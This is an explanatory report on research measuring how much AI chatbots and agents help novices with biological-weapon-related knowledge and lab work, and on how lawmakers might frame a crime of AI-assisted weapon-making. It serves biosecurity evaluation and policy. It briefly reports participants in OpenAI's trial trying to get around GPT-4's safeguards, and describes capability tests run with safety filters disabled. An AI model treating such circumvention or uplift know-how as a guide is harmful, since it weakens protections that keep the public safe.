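# AI Help in Making Biological or Nanoscale Weapons: The Evidence and the Criminal Law

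## Biological weapons, nanoscale weapons and what AI uplift means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can explain biology, help plan experiments and design new molecules. These abilities benefit medicine, but they might also help someone make a weapon. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have tried to measure how much help such a person would get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, several large developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The experts remain very unsure how much AI has raised the overall risk. Many countries already punish the making of biological weapons, mostly under laws that predate any useful AI help. Their legislators have to decide whether to create a separate crime for such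 help.

### The weapons

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or toxin, or its means of delivery, that someone makes or holds for hostile use. *Biological weapons*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes two parts, an agent and a delivery mechanism, and counts animals and plants among the possible targets. The definition depends mostly on "hostile use", so a hospital laboratory that keeps dangerous organisms to diagnose patients does not hold a weapon, and neither does a vaccine maker that grows them in quantity. For the same reason, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, forbids purposes rather than particular technologies, as Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, points out.

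A nanoscale weapon is a weapon whose harmful effect depends on structures or machines engineered at billionths of a metre. The most feared kinds, such as tiny machines that copy themselves, do not exist, and scientists dispute whether anyone could build them. General-purpose nanoscale weapons would need atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed method of building products by placing molecules exactly. Size alone would make a poor legal test, because the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells are also nanoscale products. Many viruses are about as small, though a virus that someone prepares for hostile use is already a biological weapon. There is plenty of recent research on AI help with biological weapons, but little on nanoscale weapons, and most of that is theoretical. Findings about biology therefore can't be assumed to apply to nanoscale machines that remain hypothetical.

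Biology also has the problem of dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results or skills could be used to cause harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how scientists used AI models of proteins during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would change and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Someone who wanted to cause harm might want the same predictions. Legitimate and harmful research also share materials and equipment, so an observer often cannot tell whether an experiment is harmful without knowing its purpose.

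### What an attack requires

Information is only part of what an attack requires. Someone has to intend the attack, know how to carry it out, obtain materials, have the practical skill to work with them, produce the agent and deliver it. AI may help a lot with one of these requirements and very little with another.

Most of the argument is about practical skill. Scientists use the term tacit knowledge for skills that people learn by working in a laboratory and find hard to write down. Sundaram thinks instructions from a chatbot are unlikely to be enough to produce a usable weapon, because the work needs repeated real-world testing. But she also asks how far AI-assisted training and laboratory automation might lower this barrier. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the United States Congress, makes a similar point about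 design, noting that an AI-generated DNA sequence is a prediction until somebody makes the physical DNA and tests it.

Some invented numbers show why help with one stage may change little. Suppose a person already has the intent and must succeed at the five other stages, with a 50% chance at four of them and a 1% chance at the fifth. The overall chance is the product:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

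Perfect help with one of the easier stages doubles the overall chance to 1 in 800, and perfect help with all four raises it only to 1 in 100. Raising the chance of success at the hardest stage from 1% to 10% multiplies the overall chance by ten. Real stages are less independent than this calculation assumes. The same AI system might assist with several of them, and a group with money can hire people with the skills it lacks. A government might also worry if a very small chance doubled, since the result could be a pandemic. Still, the calculation shows why Chan and colleagues want researchers to separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

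### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), defines it in nearly the same way, with internet searches, textbooks and what the person already knows as the ordinary resources.

The definition needs this baseline because so much biology is already public. A chatbot that gives a correct answer anyone could have found in five minutes provides information but almost no uplift. Testing the chatbot alone cannot show how much uplift it provides, so researchers run uplift studies, in which they give some people an AI system, give comparable people only the internet, and compare the results. The best of these studies assign people at random, as drug trials do.

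How a researcher reports the comparison also matters. Suppose 2 of 100 people finish a task with the internet and 6 of 100 finish it with AI. AI triples the success rate, but the increase is only four percentage points, and 94 of the 100 people using AI still fail. A legislator who hears only that the success rate tripled will picture something quite different from one who hears that 94 people failed.

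Measured uplift also depends on the baseline, which can shift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, compares AI with "public tools", such as search engines, open literature and online forums. But people can also download capable AI models for free. If the comparison group had last year's free models, a new model would probably show less uplift than it does against a search engine. Participants assigned to work without AI may also secretly use it, which shrinks the measured difference. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to state in advance who the imagined attacker is, what the baseline is, which stages the study covers and how large a difference will count.

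Not everyone uses "uplift" in this sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use the term. RAND, an American research institute, has used it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied it to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. Chan and colleagues define it as an ability of the AI system, with no baseline. Two "uplift" figures can be compared only if they share a population, task, AI system and comparison group, or at least if the reader knows where these differ.

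The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a realistic trial of weapon-making could itself break national security law or the treaty bans, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Even with better definitions, they would still have to judge whether success at these tasks predicts success at making a weapon.

### Chatbots, agents, design tools and open weights

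Sundaram warns against crediting AI with "near-magical qualities" and asks people to specify which AI they mean. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. For someone doing biology, they mainly find, explain and combine information, and suggest why an experiment failed.

An AI agent adds planning, memory and the use of other software to such a model, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, draws this distinction in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026).

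Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins or DNA. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), can generate new sequences. Using such tools well has usually taken expertise in both biology and computing. AI agents can now choose and run some of them for a user who lacks that expertise, so the Frontier Model Forum urges developers to test agents and tools together.

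An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers the model learns in training. The term describes how a model is released, not what it does, so a chatbot or a design tool can be open-weight, and an agent can run on an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model, and remove its safeguards. A company that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, ban users or switch the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that publishing the weights cannot be undone, and cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, safeguards on a closed model only delay misuse of its capabilities, perhaps not by much.

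Pressure to publish often comes from scientists with good reasons. When Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, researchers objected in an open letter that others could not check or build on the work. The company released the code and weights within six months, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

### Floor, ceiling and the people involved

AI might raise the floor, letting more people do what experts already can, or raise the ceiling, letting experts do something new. It can raise the floor without any scientific advance, by reducing the expertise that existing methods require. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues associate chatbots mainly with the floor and design tools mainly with the ceiling, because a new design is most useful to someone who already has a working laboratory. This division is less clear for agents that operate design tools for untrained users. Experts still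 disagree about whether AI mostly makes skilled people more efficient or mostly enables unskilled people.

The answer partly depends on whom a study counts as unskilled. In the trials, a novice is a person with little or no laboratory training, but the exact definition varies. For biology, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but had not finished a biology degree. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI companies' safety policies as of April 2026. The Emirati company G42 described a person with only introductory biology experience, while Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker.

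Trained people may gain more from AI than novices, because training helps them ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. Some also already have access to a laboratory. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat them as proof that one insider can do great harm without any advanced design.

Groups can turn information into action more easily than a person alone because they can pool skills, money and equipment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training and tried several times to make biological weapons. Its attempts failed, which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues attribute to gaps in knowledge that they think current AI could plausibly fill. No trial can confirm that AI would have changed the outcome.

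States already have experts and laboratories, so their relative gain from AI may be small. Chan and colleagues add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for states. But criminal law does little to restrain a state's own weapons programme, and a new offence would mostly reach individuals and groups. Evidence about how much AI helps the least capable actors is therefore more useful to someone drafting an offence than evidence about how much it helps the most capable.

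A well-meaning researcher whose work goes wrong can also cause harm. That researcher may have done everything an attacker would do except intend harm, so the criminal law needs a way to tell the two apart.

### The legal terms and the order of the questions

The mental element of a crime is the intention, knowledge or recklessness that a prosecutor must prove as well as the act. A preparatory offence, such as attempt or conspiracy, is complete before any harm occurs. A research exemption is wording in a statute that excludes legitimate scientific, medical or protective work from the offence.

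The main American statute on biological weapons, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §175*, applies to a person who "knowingly" develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon. It also covers attempts and conspiracies, and it exempts protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes.

A legislator who is considering a specific crime of AI-assisted weapon-making should take the questions in this order, because each answer narrows the next:

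1. Does AI give people real uplift, and if so, which people and at which stage? For nanoscale weapons, is there yet any working method that AI could help someone follow?
2. Does existing law already punish the conduct? A person who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help has still made a biological weapon.
3. What would a separate crime add that existing offences, or a heavier sentence under them, could not?
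4. Which acts should the crime cover, with what mental element, and should it reach only the user or also whoever supplied the AI?
5. What wording would keep legitimate researchers out of it?
6. Could investigators detect the offence and prosecutors prove it, or would rules for AI developers and sellers of made-to-order DNA prevent more harm than punishment could?

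## Judging tests of biological knowledge and attack planning

The cheapest tests of uplift involve no laboratory work. In some, researchers ask people to write a plan or answer hard questions, with or without AI, and specialists mark the results. In others, researchers put the questions directly to a model. In 2024, the two best-known trials comparing people with and without AI found little or no benefit from it. In 2026, another trial found that AI more than tripled the share of questions that novices answered correctly. Models improved a great deal between those dates, but the trials also used different tasks, participants and marking methods, so the change in results does not measure progress in AI alone.

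### The planning trials of 2024

In the earliest exercise, in 2023, Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to three small groups of students without scientific training, and concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical review of the early evidence, points out that no group did the same exercise with only the internet, so there was no baseline.

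Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, added the missing comparison between planning with and without AI. RAND's short account for policymakers, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), describes their study as a red-team exercise in which teams of experts posed as hostile non-state groups and planned a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, each team had up to 80 hours to work on one of four scenarios, and judges then rated the plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. The summary reports that the teams without AI scored an average of only 0.22 points higher. The assisted teams did not do significantly better, meaning that chance could easily explain any difference.

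The study's 45 participants worked in teams of three, and each team produced one plan, so there were only 15 results to compare, spread over different scenarios and models. One gifted planner could easily affect a team's plan more than the chatbot did. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the limitations of this study and of OpenAI's were serious enough that policymakers should treat both as guides to better research, not as definitive findings.

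OpenAI's trial was larger and tested people individually. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes its 100 participants, 50 with biology PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and a random half of each group also had GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Specialists marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, because a real attempt would have failed there.

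With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, a separate mark for including the necessary detail, rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI was wary of the completeness result, since language models write at length while people often leave out details they have found. AI did not save time or make the tasks feel easier. None of the differences was statistically significant.

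The trial was too small to show that AI gives no uplift, though people often cite it as finding that. Each comparison was between two groups of about 25 people. Suppose that 2 of 25 people reached a worrying score with the internet and 7 of 25 did with AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would still occur about one time in seven, so a researcher would have to call a more than threefold increase "not significant".

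Whether the result was statistically significant also depended on how many comparisons OpenAI took into account. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons, and among that many, a few differences will look impressive by luck. OpenAI applied the usual remedy, which is to require stronger evidence for each comparison, but it noted that the rise in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also questioned whether the usual statistical standard suits this problem. Scientists designed that standard to prevent false alarms, but in a warning system for weapons, missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

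Refusals further complicate the comparison between experts and students. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version, which refused something in about 10% of their conversations, and they spent part of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but the trial cannot show whether this was because they knew more biology or because they had the less restricted model. Neither version could browse the web or run data analysis, and both date from 2023, so the trial is weak evidence of what current models can do.

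One of OpenAI's observations has held up better. Its staff found more dangerous material online than they had expected, including step-by-step methods. Because biological terrorism remains rare despite this, they inferred that the main obstacles were probably a lack of laboratory access and expertise.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers mostly test new models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For biological weapons, the most widely cited benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind it, the test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical work in a virology laboratory. Many concern experiments that have gone wrong. The questions cover methods that could have harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material. They are also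 meant to test tacit knowledge.

The human scores come from specialists who had not seen the questions before. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. They averaged 22%, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues' 2026 paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). When Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialties.

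Newer models have outscored the remaining 6% of experts. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten them all. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from mid-2026, gives a score of about 54% for that model. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for both assessments, so the two scores measure the models' knowledge rather than the answers a member of the public would get.

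The marking is much of the reason that experts get only 22% in their own field, and that a model can beat all of them and still fail almost half the questions. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one and no false one. Suppose that every question had six statements and that people judged each one independently of the others. Someone who was right about 78% of the statements would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who was right about 90% would get 53%. The best models' scores are more than double the experts', but the difference in underlying knowledge could be much smaller.

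In a VCT question, an expert has also already noticed the problem, described the relevant facts and written out the possible explanations. A novice alone in a laboratory might not notice that anything was wrong, or might describe the wrong detail to the chatbot. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can advise someone who asks a good question, but weaker evidence that a beginner would ask one or could carry out the advice.

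A benchmark can also understate what a model knows if refusals are scored as zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than half of a related SecureBio test on molecular biology, yet it had the best score of any model on the questions it did answer. Scores can be too high if the questions were in the model's training data. Developers try to remove such overlaps, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that its method of finding near-duplicates can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents. Keeping a test private reduces this problem but makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions.

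### Novices with and without AI

The VCT scores did not show whether an untrained person could get the same performance out of a model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. The other seven covered rare expert knowledge, work with human pathogens, molecular biology, general laboratory research, difficult academic questions, coding for biology and a long virology design problem. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and could compare their answers. Those without it could use the internet with its AI features turned off.

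Ten of the novices, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding and design tasks, typically one each. Each of them had AI for all of their tasks or for none.

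Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. AI helped on seven of the eight task sets. On three of the four sets with expert scores, the assisted novices also beat the experts. Some average scores follow.

| Test | Novices with AI | Comparison scores |
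|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices with internet only 5.1%; experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices with internet only 10.4%; experts 31.0%; average AI alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%; best AI alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research) | 42.2% | Best AI alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 27.8% | Best AI alone 21.1% |
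| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | Novices with internet only 58.2% |

The novices beat the experts, but they had AI and up to 90 minutes on the same tests, while the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes for a question. Experts with a chatbot and more time might have done much better. The comparison does show that AI and extra time can make up for a lot of missing training, at least on questions of this kind.

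AI alone often did better than novices using it. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored almost twice as high as the assisted novices, though on Humanity's Last Exam the novices with AI beat every model working alone. People sometimes distrusted correct answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared the answers of different models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. A model's own benchmark score may therefore overstate what a novice gets from it today, but the gap could shrink as people learn to use the models better, even if the models don't improve.

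The long virology problem was the only task set that showed no uplift. All the participants received the key scientific paper before they began. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of what AI could add, because participants had to read the right source but not find it. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is shaky.

The trial has other weaknesses. Only ten people produced the results for six of the eight task sets, with one or two answering each question. The novices reported their own backgrounds, and one participant's notes mention past laboratory work. Some had experience in testing language models, which a typical novice would lack. Participants knew whether they had AI. Those without it could in principle have used it secretly, although most people doing the written tasks worked on site for hourly pay and had little reason to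 cheat. A few participants found questions from the two public benchmarks online. These weaknesses could not easily produce a gap as large as the one between 5.1% and 27.7%, but they make the exact size of the effect uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues also draw a strong conclusion about safeguards, but their data support it less well. They report that 89.6% of the participants with AI had little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards. They reached this figure by counting the people whose written notes did not mention such difficulty, not by asking them. About a quarter of the participants with AI did mention a refusal at some point. The VCT deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a model that answers its questions may be working as its developer intended. The trial found that safeguards rarely got in the way of these tasks, but it did not test what would happen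 if someone openly asked for help with a weapon.

### What "4.16 times as accurate" means

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that novices with AI were right 4.16 times as often. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues put it at just over 17%. AI therefore raised the novices from about one correct answer in 20 to a little more than one in six, or roughly three and a half times as many. Starting from the same 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%, so even at the upper end the assisted novices would get almost three-quarters of the answers wrong.

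All-or-nothing marking affects this ratio too. On the VCT, the novices' score rose more than fivefold. If each question had six independent statements, raising their accuracy on single statements from 61% to 81% would be enough to produce that rise. Both descriptions would be accurate, but "five times as good" suggests a much larger improvement than "right about four statements in five instead of three in five".

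Neither number measures how much AI changes anyone's chance of making a weapon. The test questions were separate and mostly unrelated, while a weapon project needs many decisions to be right together. If a project required three answers of this difficulty in a row, with one attempt at each, AI would raise the chance of success from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200. That is a fortyfold increase, but the project would still fail more than 99% of the time. A real person could try again, learn from mistakes or ask somebody else, which would raise the chances both with and without AI and might narrow the ratio between them. If that person could not do the physical work, both chances would be close to zero. The ratio from a written test could therefore overstate or understate the effect on a real project, and no formula converts one into the other.

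Confidence also matters, because a person working alone has no answer key. Novices who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. AI made novices' confidence somewhat more reliable, but also made them more confident overall. An attacker in the same position would often go ahead with a wrong answer and discover the mistake only in the laboratory, if at all.

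For a legislator, the trial supports the fairly narrow finding that general chatbots available in 2025 let untrained people answer technical biology questions they could not have answered with a search engine in the same time. This is real uplift in knowledge, so it is no longer reasonable to say that these models only repeat what anyone can quickly find.

### How well the sceptical case has held up

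Peppin and colleagues made the best-known argument against worrying too soon. They reviewed the published research at the end of 2024 and concluded that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. They called the evidence immature and often speculative. Several of them worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral, while others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Their argument can be judged on its merits. They described the danger as a future risk that it would be irresponsible to ignore.

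Their criticism of the early methods was mostly right. One of the four studies they tabulated had no internet baseline. Another, Anthropic's test of Claude 3, reported "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants or saying whether the result was significant. But they also relied on the weak studies more than their own criticism allowed. If the trials by RAND and OpenAI were too small and immature to establish a danger, they were also too small to rule one out.

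Part of the sceptics' case is now out of date. Zhang and colleagues included the baseline that Peppin and colleagues asked for, used several models and long sessions, and found a large and statistically significant effect. Trials since 2025 have added evidence about professional biologists. The VCT results also weaken one of the sceptics' recommendations, to concentrate on AI built specifically for biology. The sceptics had thought that language models without specialised biological data or capabilities were unlikely to present a risk, but general-purpose models then outscored every virologist tested on practical virology questions.

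Peppin and colleagues noted with concern that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four early studies. SecureBio now holds a similar position, since it developed at least five of the eight task sets in the 2026 trial and its staff helped to write the paper. This is understandable, because few organisations have the expertise and the questions are too sensitive to publish. But if SecureBio's questions share a flaw, it will affect several results that appear to be separate.

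The main sceptical argument concerned the steps that follow getting the information. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for a biological attack, and knew of no study connecting a chatbot's answers to success at the later stages. They wanted researchers to examine the whole chain from intention to release, including equipment and hands-on skill. No written test can do that, however hard its questions are. The VCT tests tacit knowledge, but choosing the right explanation for a failed experiment is different from making the experiment work. Researchers have since begun to test practical performance directly by having novices work in a laboratory with and without AI.

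## Judging laboratory trials with untrained people

In the largest laboratory test of AI uplift so far, 153 novices spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on practical biology tasks, and about half of the novices could use AI. Only nine people finished the main set of tasks, four with AI and five without it. Nine is too few to show whether AI helps a little or not at all, but the similar counts make a very large benefit unlikely. The results for single tasks suggest that AI gave some help.

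### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some biology but had little laboratory experience.

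Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety filters, so refusals probably explain little of the result. Active Site blocked chatbots, email and messaging for the internet-only group. Four people in that group admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

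The tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began with a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last task was measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants could try as often as they liked.

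Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial, meaning they filed a dated record of their main outcome before the work began. Researchers who choose an outcome afterwards can often find one that looks impressive. The trial was also blinded, so the people who judged the samples and analysed the data did not know who had used AI. The participants did know, which is unavoidable in a trial of this kind. Blinding mattered because the researchers changed some rules along the way. For example, they lowered the standard for success in virus production after the trial had ended, but they did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either one.

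The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

### What the participants achieved

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). People who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures. The percentages that Active Site and Hong and colleagues published for each task correspond to these counts:

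| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| **All three core tasks** | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

For the main outcome, Hong and colleagues report P = 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about 76% of the time. People often misread such a figure as a 76% probability that AI makes no difference. Successes were so few that two more in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the other group's.

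AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells. Eleven more people succeeded with AI than without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, it met that standard: 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025). But this comparison leaves out people who gave up, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without requiring stronger evidence for each, and they tested only for a benefit, which makes a low P value easier to reach. The result suggests a benefit but would need to be repeated.

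After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people would succeed at a task without AI, the best guess is that about 14% would succeed with it, but the data are compatible with anything from 7% to 26%. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For success at all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The combined analysis uses far more of the data than the main outcome, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test because the researchers chose it after seeing the main result.

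People with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. (Active Site's own summary says 16 of 17.) Counting steps this way overstates the evidence, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few capable people can produce a lead at every step. A more careful analysis of how far each person got found a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

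### "No effect shown" and "no effect"

The trial found no effect on its main outcome. Whether it also supports the stronger claim that AI does not help novices in the laboratory depends on how large an effect it could have missed.

The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. In absolute terms, the interval runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 better.

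When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference of almost 22 points. The results are hard to reconcile with a benefit anywhere near that size, but they are consistent with a doubling from 6% to 12%, which would be a rise of only six points.

How many people would a trial need to detect such a doubling? Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

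n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.06)²

n = 7.84 × 0.162 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two success rates would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference between them. So the trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had. With the less demanding one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, about 280 per group would be enough.

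The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at this baseline is a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had raised it that much, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two times in three.

The researchers calculated that about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power at the success rates they assumed. But the tasks were much harder than they and their advisers expected, and a trial provides little information when almost everyone in a group fails. With 350 people in each group, a doubling of the success rate would mean about 21 successes without AI and 42 with it, compared with nine altogether in the actual trial.

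The trial gives legislators decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It can't rule out that the chatbots changed the number of novices who succeeded, which was small.

### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), is sometimes cited alongside this one. Ten of the laboratory's employees each tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, a routine procedure that takes about three days. None of them had done this kind of work before. Five had the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering.

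Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. Tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without it.

Three out of five is three times one out of five, but the groups are far too small for the ratio to mean much. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people would have finished anyway, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about half the time. With five people per group, only a result as lopsided as 4 to 0 or 5 to 1 would be statistically significant. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference in the final totals. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are "consistent with" uplift, and the results are also consistent with no uplift.

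The staff's observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In preparatory sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk to them and see through a camera. It kept telling them to press red buttons on machines that had none. Volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. The o1 model seemed not to invent buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

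Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should aim for detailed description rather than statistical power, since people vary too much and success is hard to measure. They would have observers record every mistake at every stage, then turn the findings into tests that developers can run on each new model. This is a good way to learn how AI helps or misleads a beginner, but it is less useful for deciding whether the help is large enough to justify a new law. That decision requires a reliable estimate of how many people would have succeeded without AI, which ten volunteers can't provide.

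### The gap between knowledge and manual skill

In the written tests by Zhang and colleagues, AI more than tripled the share of questions that novices answered correctly. In the Active Site trial, which used models of the same generation, the benefit was small or absent. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes from the two studies that AI is breaking down the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. Trained scientists may have a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

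Some results of the Active Site trial fit this account. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration teaches some skills better than text does, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident in it, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

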